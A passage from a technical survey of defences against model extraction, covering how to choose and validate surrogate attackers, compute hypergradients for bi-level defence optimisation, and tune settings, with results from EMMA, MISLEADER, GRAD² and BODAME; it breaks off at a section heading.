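A surrogate that is too simple makes a useless defence look good. Suppose the original model outputs 0 for every input. Users' inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the attacker's between 0 and 2. The defender releases a model that outputs 0 up to $x=1$ and $10(x-1)$ beyond it, so the outputs users get don't change. A surrogate that can fit only straight lines learns $5x-2.5$ from the attacker's inputs, which has a mean squared error of about 2.1 on users' inputs. But a real clone that can represent one bend copies the released model exactly, so it makes no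 errors on users' inputs.

A surrogate that can copy anything causes the opposite problem, because releasing the original model unchanged then best satisfies MISLEADER's objective. If real attackers are less capable than the surrogate, the defender has given up protection it could have had.

Wu and colleagues tested EMMA with a ResNet34 surrogate against an attacker whose clone used a different architecture, DenseNet121. They found that the defence lost little of its effect, though they only plotted the clone's accuracy against the users' and gave no exact values. They ran two tests, both with unfamiliar queries (CIFAR-100 images to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the reverse). EMMA works best against such queries, so the tests don't show how well it transfers when queries resemble users' inputs.

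Cheng and colleagues trained three released models for CIFAR-10, using ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, and attacked each with data-free clones of all three architectures. For each released model, the clone with the same architecture was significantly more accurate than the other two. Cheng and colleagues take this as a reason to combine different architectures in an ensemble.

The result is surprising because each released model was trained against a surrogate of its own architecture. If the defence had been too specific to its surrogate, it should have worked best against the matching clone. A shared architecture probably makes a model easier to copy, and this seems to have outweighed the benefit of simulating the right type of clone. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the surrogate's architecture always changed along with the released model's, so a cleaner test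 would change only the surrogate's architecture.

MISLEADER's results in the earlier table were for ResNet18 clones. Cheng and colleagues also tested the full ensemble against the other two types, again on CIFAR-10:

| Clone | Posteriors, no defence | Posteriors, MISLEADER | Labels, no defence | Labels, MISLEADER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet18 | 87.36% | 40.70% | 84.67% | 71.04% |
| MobileNetV2 | 75.23% | 39.82% | 79.28% | 67.46% |
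| DenseNet121 | 73.89% | 31.73% | 68.87% | 60.43% |

The defence reduced the accuracy of all three clones, by 35 to 47 points with posteriors and 8 to 14 with labels. But all three architectures were also in the ensemble and had served as surrogates, so the table doesn't show how well the defence would work against a clone with a different architecture.

### Starting weights and training length

MAD used a surrogate with random weights, which resembles a clone only at the very start of its training. *How to Steer Your Adversary*, which introduced GRAD², examined the choice more closely. It reports that perturbations designed for a surrogate transfer to the attacker's network, and that the defence is stronger if the surrogate first trains on the attacker's queries. Stopping that training early strengthens the defence further. A likely reason is that a fully trained surrogate already gives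 the correct class a probability near 1, so further training on that class barely changes its weights. A real clone has not reached that point for much of its training.

Wu and colleagues tested MAD with random surrogate weights, and also MIN-IP, the version of GRAD² that closely resembles MAD, with a surrogate trained for 10 epochs. MIN-IP left the attacker with a less accurate clone than MAD did in 9 of 18 comparisons (all six on the bird photographs, but only three of the twelve on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). These results give no sign of a dependable gain from training the surrogate, but they are only a rough check because the two defences also search for their answers differently.

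GRAD²'s surrogate also becomes less like a real clone as the clone trains, because the surrogate learns from the original model's answers and then stays fixed, while the clone learns from the perturbed answers. EMMA reduces this problem by training its surrogate on perturbed answers as the matrix changes.

Stopping the surrogate's training early is risky if the defender judges the defence by that surrogate's errors. If each training step closed a tenth of the remaining gap between a clone's answer and the released model's, 15 steps would close 79% of the gap and 50 steps more than 99%. A defender who simulated only 15 steps could mistake the remaining 21% for protection, when an attacker who trained for longer would remove it. In the digit experiment by Mori and colleagues, the attacker trained only the clone's final layers, for 15 steps of 64 images each. The attackers in the GRAD² and EMMA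 experiments trained for 50 and 100 epochs.

### Queries

A defence could also overfit to the queries in the simulation. Mori and colleagues checked for this in their digit experiment, using the case where the defence had worked. They kept the released model fixed and trained new clones on 768 new queries, choosing the batches at random in each of ten runs. The clones were almost exactly as accurate as the one in the defender's simulation, consistent with the earlier wine experiment, so the defence did not depend on individual images. However, the new queries came from the same distribution, and the clone's training settings did not change.

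Wu and colleagues also changed the distribution of the attacker's queries. They optimised EMMA's matrix on images that resembled users' inputs, then used it against an attacker who sent unfamiliar ones. It still gave considerable protection compared with a matrix made for the unfamiliar images, though here too they published curves without numerical values. This is encouraging, because a defender usually has realistic images to train on. Their experiment didn't cover the more dangerous mistake, which is to prepare for unfamiliar queries and then face an attacker with realistic ones.

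They also tested EMMA against two data-free attacks, DFMS and MAZE, although EMMA's training loop contains no generator. When users lost two points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, the DFMS clone's accuracy fell from 90.56% to 65.18%, and the MAZE clone's from 90.23% to 73.18%. These reductions of 25 and 17 points are between the 32 points EMMA achieved against CIFAR-100 queries and the 11 points against queries that resembled users' inputs. The matrix therefore also worked against attackers that the defender had not simulated. The size of the effect may depend on the implementation, since Truong and colleagues could not reproduce MAZE's published results.

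Cheng and colleagues tested MISLEADER against the reverse mismatch using KnockoffNets, an attack that sends existing images. The defence cut the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.39% to 54.85%. The queries may have been less similar to the original model's training data than the paper says. The undefended clone's accuracy was close to the 85.17% that Wu and colleagues obtained with CIFAR-100 images, and well below the 91.78% they obtained with images similar to the training data. The comparison is loose because the networks differed.

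### One attacker or several

A defender who is unsure about the attacker can simulate several, but must train a clone for each one and decide how to combine the clones' accuracies into one objective. Suppose one defence leaves three clones with accuracies of 40%, 40% and 85%, and another leaves all three at 60%. The first has the lower average, 55%, but an attacker who can try all three methods gets an 85% clone. A defender who minimises the accuracy of the best clone would choose the second defence, but the result then depends heavily on the strongest surrogate, which may be stronger than any real attacker.

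MISLEADER trains three surrogates, each against a different released model, so no released model is trained against all three. The defender could instead use one surrogate and hope that whatever harms it also harms the others.

### When harming one attacker harms the rest

*Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a condition under which this hope is justified. A smart meter records a household's total electricity use, and an attacker can use this record to infer which appliances are running and so what the residents are doing. The defender controls a home battery, which charges and discharges in patterns copied from real kettles, toasters and other appliances.

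The simulated attacker, or proxy, is a network trained to reconstruct ordinary household load. It stays fixed while the defender learns which appliances to imitate and when. The defender earns a reward when the proxy's error rises. The proxy does not identify appliances, so it is an open question whether its errors reflect those of real attackers.

Let $\theta$ be the settings of the battery's control policy, $R_p$ the proxy's error and $\bar R$ the average error of all the attackers the household might face. (Zhang and Mustafa call these quantities "risk", so a higher risk means more privacy.) In terms of $\theta$, their condition is

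$$\langle \nabla R_p,\nabla \bar R\rangle\;\ge\;\gamma\,\|\nabla R_p\|^2-\varepsilon,\qquad \gamma>0,$$

where each gradient $\nabla$ is the direction in which changing $\theta$ raises that error fastest, and $\varepsilon$ allows for imperfect transfer. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the two gradients must be less than 90° apart.

Suppose the proxy's gradient is $(2,0)$ and the attackers' average gradient is $(0.5,3)$. Their inner product is 1 and the squared length of the proxy's gradient is 4, so the condition holds with $\gamma=1/4$. A step of 0.1 times the proxy's gradient raises the proxy's error by about 0.4 and the attackers' by about 0.1. The defence works, but measuring it on the proxy overestimates the benefit fourfold. If the attackers' gradient were $(-0.5,3)$, the same step would lower their error by about 0.1 while still raising the proxy's by about 0.4.

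For a step of size $\eta$, Zhang and Mustafa prove that

$$\bar R_{\text{new}}-\bar R_{\text{old}}\;\ge\;\eta\big(\gamma\|\nabla R_p\|^2-\varepsilon\big)-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\|\nabla R_p\|^2,$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the attackers' gradient can change. A small enough step therefore helps if $\varepsilon$ is less than $\gamma\|\nabla R_p\|^2$. As the proxy's error levels off during training, its gradient shrinks towards zero, and the guarantee lapses unless $\varepsilon$ shrinks as well. The result also concerns an average, so one attacker may become more accurate while the others get worse.

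The defender can't check the condition directly because $\bar R$ depends on unknown attackers. Zhang and Mustafa acknowledge this and offer indirect evidence from six attackers that the defender did not use in training, ranging from an optimisation method to Transformer networks. On a British dataset, the defence raised the attackers' error in estimating appliances' power use by 107% on average and reduced their F1 score for detecting when appliances were on by 79%. The figures for an American dataset were 166% and 80%. Changing the proxy's architecture made only a modest difference. On the British data, the error rose by 107% with a Transformer, 101% with a recurrent network and 94% with a convolutional one.

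This is good evidence that the defence transfers, but Zhang and Mustafa go further and treat it as a sign that the gradients align. Almost any disturbance to the load can confuse an attacker trained on undisturbed data. Random battery use raised the error by 19%, and an earlier defence that optimised an information-theoretic measure instead of this proxy raised it by 94%. A good final result also doesn't show that each training step helped.

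A defender can check the condition for a sample of known attackers by measuring their errors before and after a few updates made with the proxy. In the smart-meter experiments, this takes fairly little computation because the attackers stay fixed. In model extraction, the defender would have to train new clones on each version of the released model. In either case, the defender can't be certain that the result holds for attackers outside the sample.

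### A procedure for choosing and validating a surrogate

These results suggest the following procedure for model extraction.

1. List the plausible attackers by architecture, source and number of queries, and whether they train on posteriors or labels. Divide them into surrogates for the training loop, clones for choosing settings, and clones for the final test. The final group should include an architecture and a source of queries that the other two lack.
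2. Let each candidate surrogate copy the undefended original model. Reject it if its copy is much less accurate than known attacks achieve with the same number of queries.
3. Distil the surrogate from the original model and save it at several stopping points. Train a small trial defence against each version, and keep the one whose defence does most harm to the second group of clones.
4. During the full training run, save the released model at intervals and train the second group of clones on it from scratch. Stop if the surrogate's error keeps rising but theirs doesn't.
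5. Freeze the released model and train the final group from new starting weights until their accuracy stops improving. Train the same clones on the undefended model for comparison.
6. Compare the reductions in accuracy. If the surrogate loses 30 points and a clone in the final group loses 6, four-fifths of the apparent protection was specific to the surrogate. Judge the defence by the most accurate clone, at a stated cost to users.

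## Computing the gradient, convergence and tuning

Once the defender has chosen a surrogate attacker, it needs to know how a small change in the released answers would alter the surrogate's weights after training. The derivative that includes this effect is called the hypergradient. The defender could measure it by changing one parameter of the released model at a time and retraining the surrogate, but with a million parameters, it would have to retrain the surrogate a million times for a single update. Practical methods therefore approximate the hypergradient, and a poor approximation can make the defender fail to find a defence.

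A small example shows how. The true answer is 0, and the defender releases an answer $t$, with $|t|$ at most $\varepsilon$. The clone is a single number $\theta$, trained to minimise $(\theta-t)^2/2$. The defender minimises

$$\frac{\lambda t^2}{2}-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\theta^2}{2},$$

where the trade-off weight $\lambda$ multiplies the users' error, as in EMMA, and $1-\lambda$ multiplies the clone's.

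A fully trained clone copies the released answer, so $\theta=t$ and the objective becomes $(2\lambda-1)t^2/2$. A good method should therefore have the defender release the true answer when $\lambda$ is above 0.5 and distort it as much as the budget $\varepsilon$ allows when $\lambda$ is below 0.5.

### Deriving the hypergradient

Let $F(x,y)$ be the defender's objective and $G(x,y)$ the attacker's loss, as in the general bi-level form. The trained clone is $y^*(x)$, so the defender really minimises $\Phi(x)=F(x,y^*(x))$. By the chain rule,

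$$\nabla\Phi(x)=\nabla_xF+\Big(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_yF .$$

The first term is the direct effect of the released answers, and the second is their effect through the clone. The only unknown is $dy^*/dx$, the clone's response.

Training ends where the slope of the attacker's loss is zero, so $\nabla_yG(x,y^*(x))=0$. This holds for every $x$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $x$ is also zero:

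$$\nabla^2_{yx}G+\nabla^2_{yy}G\,\frac{dy^*}{dx}=0 .$$

The matrix $\nabla^2_{yy}G$ is called the Hessian. It records how sharply the attacker's loss curves in each direction. If it has an inverse, solving for $dy^*/dx$ and substituting gives

$$\nabla\Phi(x)=\nabla_xF-\nabla^2_{xy}G\,\big[\nabla^2_{yy}G\big]^{-1}\nabla_yF .$$

In the example, $\nabla_xF=\lambda t$ and $\nabla_yF=-(1-\lambda)\theta$, the Hessian is 1, and the mixed derivative is −1. The hypergradient is therefore $\lambda t-(1-\lambda)\theta$, which equals $(2\lambda-1)t$ once the clone has copied $t$. This is the slope of the exact objective, so a method that follows it switches at $\lambda=0.5$.

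### Implicit differentiation and unrolling

Implicit differentiation applies the formula directly. For a clone with 100 million weights, the Hessian has $10^{16}$ entries, or about 40 petabytes at four bytes each. The defender can avoid storing it by solving $[\nabla^2_{yy}G]\,v=\nabla_yF$ for the vector $v$ with an iterative method, which only needs the product of the Hessian with one vector at a time. Each product takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients.

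Xian and colleagues approximate the inverse with a Neumann series. For a Hessian $H$ and a small enough step size $a$, it is

$$H^{-1}\approx a\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}(I-aH)^i .$$

(The formula printed in their paper sums powers of $H$, which gives the inverse of $I-H$ rather than of $H$.) They estimate that the time grows with the number of terms times the square of the number of weights. Hessian-vector products avoid this quadratic growth. The thesis *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) describes using implicit differentiation to tune millions of settings together with a network's weights, with only a few times the memory and computation of ordinary training.

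Unrolling differentiates the training steps themselves. If the attacker uses gradient descent, each step is $y_{k+1}=y_k-a\nabla_yG(x,y_k)$. Let $Z_k=dy_k/dx$ be the clone's response so far. Differentiating the step gives

$$Z_{k+1}=\big(I-a\nabla^2_{yy}G\big)Z_k-a\nabla^2_{yx}G .$$

Mori and colleagues use this recursion in the neural-network version of BODAME. They start with $Z_0=0$, because the clone's initial weights don't depend on the defence, and update $Z$ alongside the clone. After the last step they multiply $Z^\top$ by $\nabla_yF$. But $Z$ has one row for each clone weight and one column for each of the defender's settings, so storing it would take four terabytes with a million of each. In their experiment, they trained only the final layers of both networks, which made the matrix much smaller.

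The software can also compute the same derivative backwards from the last step. This avoids the large matrix but requires storing or recomputing the clone's weights at every step, so longer training takes more memory or time.

Unrolling gives the exact gradient for an attacker who starts from the simulated weights and takes the simulated steps, while implicit differentiation models an attacker who trains until the loss stops falling. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) shows that if training settles at a fixed point, differentiating through the whole run gives the implicit formula, and unrolling a few steps from that point corresponds to keeping a few terms of the Neumann series.

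### Stopping early changes the trade-off

Suppose that in the example the clone has already copied the answer, so $\theta=t$, and the defender unrolls one training step of size 0.1 from there, treating the clone's starting value as fixed. If $t$ rose by 1, this step would raise $\theta$ by 0.1, so the defender counts only a tenth of the clone's true response.

After $k$ steps of size $a$, the share it counts is $s=1-(1-a)^k$. Its gradient is then $\lambda t-(1-\lambda)s\,t$, and it distorts the answer only if

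$$\lambda<\frac{s}{1+s}.$$

With one step of size 0.1, the switch moves from 0.5 to 0.091. With ten steps it is at 0.394, and with fifty at 0.499. A single step of size 0.01 puts it at about 0.01. At $\lambda=0.3$, the ten-step defender therefore uses its whole budget, as it should, while the one-step defender releases the true answer. The number and size of the inner steps act as a hidden trade-off weight on the protection term.

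This affects EMMA. Wu and colleagues call their procedure alternating, but the update of the matrix $T$ differentiates through one surrogate step. In their formula, the step size $\alpha$ multiplies the gradient of the misinformation loss but not that of the alignment loss. They set $\alpha$ to the surrogate's normal learning rate, which starts at 0.1 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.01 for the bird photographs. All else being equal, $\lambda=0.5$ with the larger step would give the same balance between the two losses as $\lambda=0.09$ with the smaller one. Copying $\lambda$ from one dataset to another could therefore produce a very different defence.

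More steps help, but it's hard to know how many are enough. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied the related problem of choosing a network's learning rate by unrolling its training. With 100 unrolled steps, the chosen rates were too small by several orders of magnitude, so a setting that looks best after a short run can be bad for the full run.

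The clone's starting point also matters. If the defender restarts the clone from the correct answer, 0, before every update, ten steps bring it to $0.651t$, and its squared error is only 42% of a fully trained clone's. The switch is then at 0.298. This result is right for an attacker who starts at 0 and stops after ten steps, but the best defence against an attacker who keeps training is different.

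### When alternation is enough

In the simplest method, plain alternation, the defender trains the surrogate, holds its weights fixed while updating the released model, and repeats. In the example, fixing $\theta$ leaves only the gradient $\lambda t$, which pulls $t$ towards zero, so the defender never finds the defence for any positive $\lambda$, however small.

Plain alternation would also fail for EMMA because it removes the virtual step, and the misinformation loss depends on the matrix only through that step. The matrix would then be trained only by the alignment loss, which would push it towards leaving confident answers unchanged.

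Zero-sum problems are different. In these, $\nabla_yF=-\nabla_yG$, and both are zero when the clone is fully trained. The second term of the hypergradient then vanishes, and the clone's response no longer matters. This is the idea behind Danskin's theorem. For a smooth problem with a unique best reply, it gives

$$\nabla_x\Big[\min_yG(x,y)\Big]=\nabla_xG\big(x,y^*(x)\big).$$

If several replies tie, the minimum may have a kink, where the slope depends on the direction of movement.

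MISLEADER's min-max objective has this form, so alternation gives the correct gradient if the surrogate is at an exact optimum. Suppose the defender in the example is rewarded for the clone's disagreement with the released answer, and minimises $\lambda t^2/2-(1-\lambda)(\theta-t)^2/2$. Once $\theta=t$, the alternating gradient is $\lambda t$, so alternation finds the best choice, $t=0$, for every positive $\lambda$.

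This fails if the surrogate is undertrained. If $\theta$ is still 0, the gradient is $(2\lambda-1)t$, so for $\lambda<0.5$ the defender increases the distortion because the surrogate's delay in copying $t$ looks like protection. Checking that the surrogate has finished training is therefore especially important in a min-max defence.

### Using two clones instead of second derivatives

Newer methods use only ordinary gradients. In the version that Chen, Ji and Zhang (2025), in *On the Condition Number Dependency in Bilevel Optimization*, describe, the defender solves

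$$\min_{x,y}\;F(x,y)+\sigma\big[G(x,y)-G(x,y^*(x))\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is a large penalty. The bracket measures how much worse the clone $y$ fits the released answers than the best possible clone does. It is zero only for a best reply, so a large $\sigma$ keeps $y$ close to one.

The defender trains two clones. The first minimises the attacker's loss as usual. The second, $y_\sigma$, accepts a slightly worse fit in return for a better value of $F$. The gradient for the released model is

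$$\nabla_xF(x,y_\sigma)+\sigma\big[\nabla_xG(x,y_\sigma)-\nabla_xG(x,y^*)\big],$$

and Danskin's theorem is the reason the first clone can stay fixed in the last term.

In the example, the switch occurs at 0.512 with $\sigma=10$ and at 0.501 with $\sigma=100$. The error now favours distortion, because the second clone is a little further from the true answer than a real clone would be. Raising $\sigma$ reduces this bias but also magnifies any noise in the difference between the two gradients.

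| Method | Memory | Time for one update | Bias | Switch in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Implicit differentiation | A few extra vectors the size of the clone | Train the clone, then solve a linear system | Small if both are nearly complete | 0.500 |
| Full unrolling, forwards | Clone weights times defender's settings | Grows with both the steps and the settings | None if the attacker trains exactly as simulated | Approaches 0.500 |
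| Full unrolling, backwards | Grows with the number of steps | A few times the clone's training | As above | Approaches 0.500 |
| One-step unrolling | One extra copy of the clone | A few gradients | Counts one step of the clone's response | 0.091 |
| Plain alternation | No extra copy | One gradient after training the clone | Ignores the response; correct in a zero-sum game at the inner optimum | Never |
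| First-order penalty, $\sigma=10$ | Two clones | Train both clones, then a few gradients | Shrinks as $\sigma$ grows | 0.512 |

A defender who is learning only a small matrix, as in EMMA, could unroll ten steps and compare the result with that of unrolling one. For a large released model, implicit differentiation or a penalty method is more practical.

### What convergence theorems guarantee

Most theorems about these methods require the inner problem to be strongly convex, meaning that the attacker's loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The attacker then has exactly one best reply, which changes smoothly with the released answers, and the Hessian has an inverse. Ridge regression meets this condition, but the usual training loss of a neural network does not.

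*Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) notes that if the attacker's loss is merely convex, the defender's objective may jump and may have no stationary point. For example, suppose the attacker chooses $y$ between −1 and 1 to minimise $xy$. The best reply jumps from 1 to −1 as $x$ changes from slightly negative to slightly positive. The paper studies a condition between convexity and strong convexity that covers losses such as $y^4$, which is flat at its lowest point but has only one minimum.

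*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) also drops strong convexity, but it still assumes ordinary convexity and a condition on the curvature near the solution. Limiting the attacker's choices doesn't remove the difficulty. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) reviews methods for such constrained problems and finds that most of the analysis still assumes convexity.

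Even when the conditions hold, the usual guarantee is only that the method reaches a stationary point, where the hypergradient is zero or nearly zero, and that point may be a poor solution. In the example, the hypergradient $(2\lambda-1)t$ is zero at $t=0$ for every $\lambda$, so a run that starts from the undefended model meets the guarantee but never moves. When $\lambda<0.5$, this is the worst choice available. The defender can avoid it by starting with a small random distortion, but larger problems may have other bad stationary points that are harder to recognise.

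The theorems also bound the computation needed in the hardest cases. Let $\delta$ be the largest hypergradient the defender will accept, and let $\kappa$ be the condition number, roughly the ratio of the steepest to the gentlest curvature of the attacker's loss. Chen and colleagues prove that, without noise, gradient methods need at least about $\kappa^{5/2}/\delta^2$ evaluations. The best known methods need about $\kappa^{7/2}/\delta^2$, though this figure uses a broader condition number, which can be larger. Zero-sum problems need only about $\sqrt{\kappa}/\delta^2$. If $\kappa$ is 100, the lower bound for bi-level problems is 10,000 times the zero-sum figure, ignoring constants. This is a computational reason to use shortcuts like MISLEADER's, even though they change the defender's objective.

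Training on small random batches makes the gradients noisy, so even more of them are needed. *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2025) gives lower bounds for methods that use standard gradients, and Chen and colleagues prove that with noise such methods need at least about $\kappa^{9/2}/\delta^4$ gradients. Gu, Wu and Yang (2026) prove a higher bound, showing that when noise dominates, the number of gradients must grow at least as fast as $\kappa^8/\delta^6$. The best known gradient-only methods already have the same dependence on $\delta$, so no new method of this type can improve it.

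In the results that Chen and colleagues collect, methods that use Hessian-vector products need a number of evaluations proportional to $1/\delta^4$. Making $\delta$ ten times smaller multiplies their work by 10,000 and that of gradient-only methods by a million. The penalty method, whose steps need less computation, is therefore most attractive when a rough solution is enough.

Xian and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for their extraction problem, described earlier. Their algorithm updates the clones fastest, the server's choice of defence more slowly and the attacker's queries slowest, so that each player responds to opponents who have nearly settled. The theorem requires the inner problem to be strongly convex and to have a closed-form solution, meaning a formula that gives the trained clone exactly. It guarantees that a randomly chosen step of the run is close to stationary on average,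 but does not cover the last step.

Their experiments used logistic regression and neural networks, which have no such formula. In the synthetic test, the outer variables changed after every five training steps of the clones, and the training loss settled within 100 iterations, but the theorem doesn't explain why. In the test on handwritten digits, the clone's performance curve had several sharp spikes, which the authors attribute mainly to changes in which defence was best.

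### What goes wrong with neural networks

A neural network can usually fit the released answers in many ways. Suppose a clone has two weights, and its output is their sum on every attacker query but the first weight alone on every user input. If the released answer is 1, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all fit perfectly, but their outputs on user inputs are 1, 0.5 and 0. The loss is flat along the line that joins these solutions, so its Hessian has no inverse.

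Training reaches one of these solutions, depending on where it starts. Gradient descent from (0, 0) arrives at (0.5, 0.5), while from (1, 0) it doesn't move. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, compare restarting the inner model at every outer update with continuing from its previous weights. They find that the final solution depends heavily on this choice, and also on how the hypergradient is approximated. A defender should therefore copy the attacker's likely starting method as well as its architecture. An attacker normally trains a fresh clone after the defence is fixed, so a surrogate carried over from update to update may end at a different solution from the clone's.

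The surrogate can also stop at a point that no sensible attacker would choose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity*, illustrate this with

$$F=(x-2)^2+y^2,\qquad G=\tfrac14y^4-\tfrac12xy^2 .$$

For positive $x$, the follower's loss $G$ has two lowest points, at $y=\pm\sqrt{x}$, with a hump between them at $y=0$. The slope is zero at all three points, so a method that checks only the slope can settle on $x=2$ and $y=0$, where $F$ is 0 and the leader's solution seems perfect. A follower who minimised $G$ would move to $y=\pm\sqrt2$, which raises $F$ to 2. The leader's best choice is $x=1.5$, where $F$ is 1.75.

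The four earlier methods in their comparison all ended at such false solutions. Their method, PROBE, gives the inner variable small random pushes so that it moves off local maxima and saddle points (points that are lowest in some directions and highest in others). It also adds a small multiple $\mu$ of the identity matrix to the Hessian to make it invertible, and solves the resulting linear system with a few steps of the conjugate gradient method. The error after $T$ iterations falls in proportion to $T^{-2/5}$, so making it ten times smaller takes about 316 times as many iterations.

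PROBE finds a local minimum for the follower, provided every saddle point has a direction that curves downwards. A real attacker could start from other weights and reach a better minimum, which may exist elsewhere. The added $\mu$ also reduces the clone's calculated response. In the one-dimensional example, $\mu=0.1$ would move the switch from 0.5 to 0.476, so $\mu$ is another hidden trade-off weight. In their theory, however, Zhang and colleagues shrink it over time.

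Training can also cycle instead of converging. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. When both are at zero, neither can gain by moving alone. If they start anywhere else and take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, their distance from zero grows by about 0.5% per step. If they take turns, they keep circling without settling. In a defence, the clone could learn one distortion, and the defender could then switch to another and later return to the first. Updating the defender more slowly and training the surrogate more thoroughly usually help, but they don't guarantee convergence for neural networks.

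These difficulties come partly from the bi-level problem itself, not only from current algorithms. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) proves that the outer objective can be arbitrarily badly behaved even when both players' losses are perfectly smooth. Almost any function that takes its lower value wherever it jumps can be the outer objective, and a follower with only three variables is enough to produce it.

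The bi-level problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even when both losses are polynomials, which puts it one level above the class NP. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP problem, even if finding one is hard. Checking a proposed defence and clone in a bi-level problem means showing that no other clone fits the released answers better, which can itself be hard. Bolte and colleagues conclude that some regularity in the inner problem is necessary. Their results concern the worst cases, so gradient methods may still find useful defences in practice, as EMMA's results suggest.

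### The cost of a third level

A third player adds another response to the chain. In the general tri-level form, $x$ affects the bottom player's choice $z$ partly by changing the middle player's choice $y$. One term in the gradient of Giovannelli and colleagues is

$$\nabla^2_{xy}\bar f\,\big[\nabla^2_{yy}\bar f\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{yz}f_3\,\big[\nabla^2_{zz}f_3\big]^{-1}\,\nabla_zf_1 ,$$

where $\bar f$ is the middle player's objective with the bottom player's reply substituted into it. The term multiplies two inverse Hessians. The one for $\bar f$ also depends on how the bottom player's reply curves, which involves third derivatives of $f_3$. An error in the bottom player's solution therefore affects the calculation for both players above.

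The number of training steps multiplies too. If each outer update needs ten steps of the middle player, and each of those needs ten steps of the bottom player, 1,000 outer updates take 100,000 steps of the bottom player.

In data-free extraction, the clone and the generator play a zero-sum game, so by Danskin's theorem the attacker can update the clone while treating a fully trained generator as fixed. The defender can't treat the generator as fixed, because the defender's hypergradient contains second derivatives of the clone's loss. Unlike the first derivative, these depend on how the generator would respond to a changed clone.

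### Staying within the users' budget

BODAME's gradient algorithm enforces a ceiling on harm to users during training. Mori and colleagues add a log barrier, $b\log(\varepsilon-L_c)$, to the objective that the defender maximises, where $L_c$ is the average harm to users, $\varepsilon$ is the ceiling and $b$ sets the strength of the barrier. The barrier falls towards minus infinity as $L_c$ approaches $\varepsilon$, and its gradient pushes the model away from the ceiling with a strength proportional to $b/(\varepsilon-L_c)$. Their digit experiment uses $b=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, so this factor is 0.2 when $L_c$ is at half the ceiling and 10 when it is at 99% of it.

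Each update then runs as follows.

1. Start the clone from its known initial weights, train it for $T$ steps on the released answers, and update $Z$ at each step.
2. Compute the hypergradient of the clone's error and add the gradient of the barrier.
3. Take a step in that direction and measure $L_c$ on the full set of reserved user inputs.
4. If $L_c$ has reached the ceiling, return to the previous model, halve the step and try again.

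The last step is called backtracking. The algorithm must start strictly inside the budget, so it can start from the original model, whose harm to users is zero. It measures $L_c$ on all 1,957 reserved images because a random batch might miss a violation. This guarantees that $L_c$ stays within the limit on those images, but it could still exceed the limit on other inputs from users.

The barrier leaves part of the error budget unused. If the clone's error and the users' error were both equal to $u$, the defender would maximise $u+b\log(\varepsilon-u)$ and stop at $u=\varepsilon-b$. With the settings above, it would use 90% of the budget, although the best defence uses all of it. The published algorithm therefore includes an option to reduce $b$ towards zero during training.

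In the digit experiment, Mori and colleagues used a starting step size of 0.3 and fixed the number of outer steps at 15 in advance, so the run gives no evidence that the defence had stopped improving.

### Choosing the settings

Because of the hidden weights, the defender should settle the number and size of the surrogate's steps before tuning $\lambda$. Changing the steps later alters what $\lambda$ means. One way to choose the number of unrolled steps is to keep doubling it until the defence barely changes. If memory runs out first, the defender can compare the result with one from implicit differentiation.

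The training losses should also be smooth. In *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, Zheng and Li (2025) altered the data given to a clustering method and measured how much the resulting groups changed. The groups stayed the same under moderate alterations, and beyond that the measure rose in steps. A clone's error rate also moves in steps if it counts wrong labels, because a small change in the answers usually flips no labels and so gives a zero gradient. Defenders can train with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy and keep the error rate for evaluation.

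Wu and colleagues adjusted the next setting, $\lambda$, until users lost one, two or five points of accuracy, and compared defences at each level. This is much fairer than comparing defences at the same $\lambda$, and the ranking can change with the level. On CIFAR-10, with queries that resembled users' inputs, EMMA left the clone 3.5 points less accurate than Adaptive Misinformation did when users lost one point, but did slightly worse when they lost five.

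A comparison at equal loss of accuracy for users should include an unoptimised defence. Wu and colleagues tested random noise, which mixes each posterior with a randomly chosen wrong class. On the bird photographs, with similar queries and a one-point loss for users, it left the clone 46.58% accurate, about four points lower than MAD or GRAD² did but about ten points higher than EMMA did. Random noise did better than MAD and GRAD² in all six tests on birds, though usually worse on the CIFAR datasets. EMMA beat it in every test. Orekondy and colleagues had found that choosing the class at random made MAD much weaker, so the value of optimising the direction of the perturbation seems to depend on the task and the experimental set-up.

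If sweeping $\lambda$ produces only very weak or very strong defences, the objective may have a jump like the one in the example. In that case, limiting the harm to users directly gives better control.

The stopping rule also needs care. Wu and colleagues stop when the average change in EMMA's matrix between epochs falls below 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 for the other datasets. Entries average 0.1 in a ten-class matrix and 0.01 in a 100-class matrix. If the change is averaged over entries, the rule allows changes of a tenth of a typical entry for CIFAR-10 and a hundredth for CIFAR-100. The looser rule may partly explain why CIFAR-10 runs varied widely in the earlier comparison with a uniform matrix. On the other two datasets, the spread for the optimised matrix was below one point.

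A small change doesn't prove that the matrix is good, because lowering its learning rate makes every change smaller. That rate was 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for the others. (Anyone who reimplements EMMA should note that the paper calls this rate β in its method section and γ in its list of settings, and swaps the surrogate's rate accordingly.)

### Recognising a failed run

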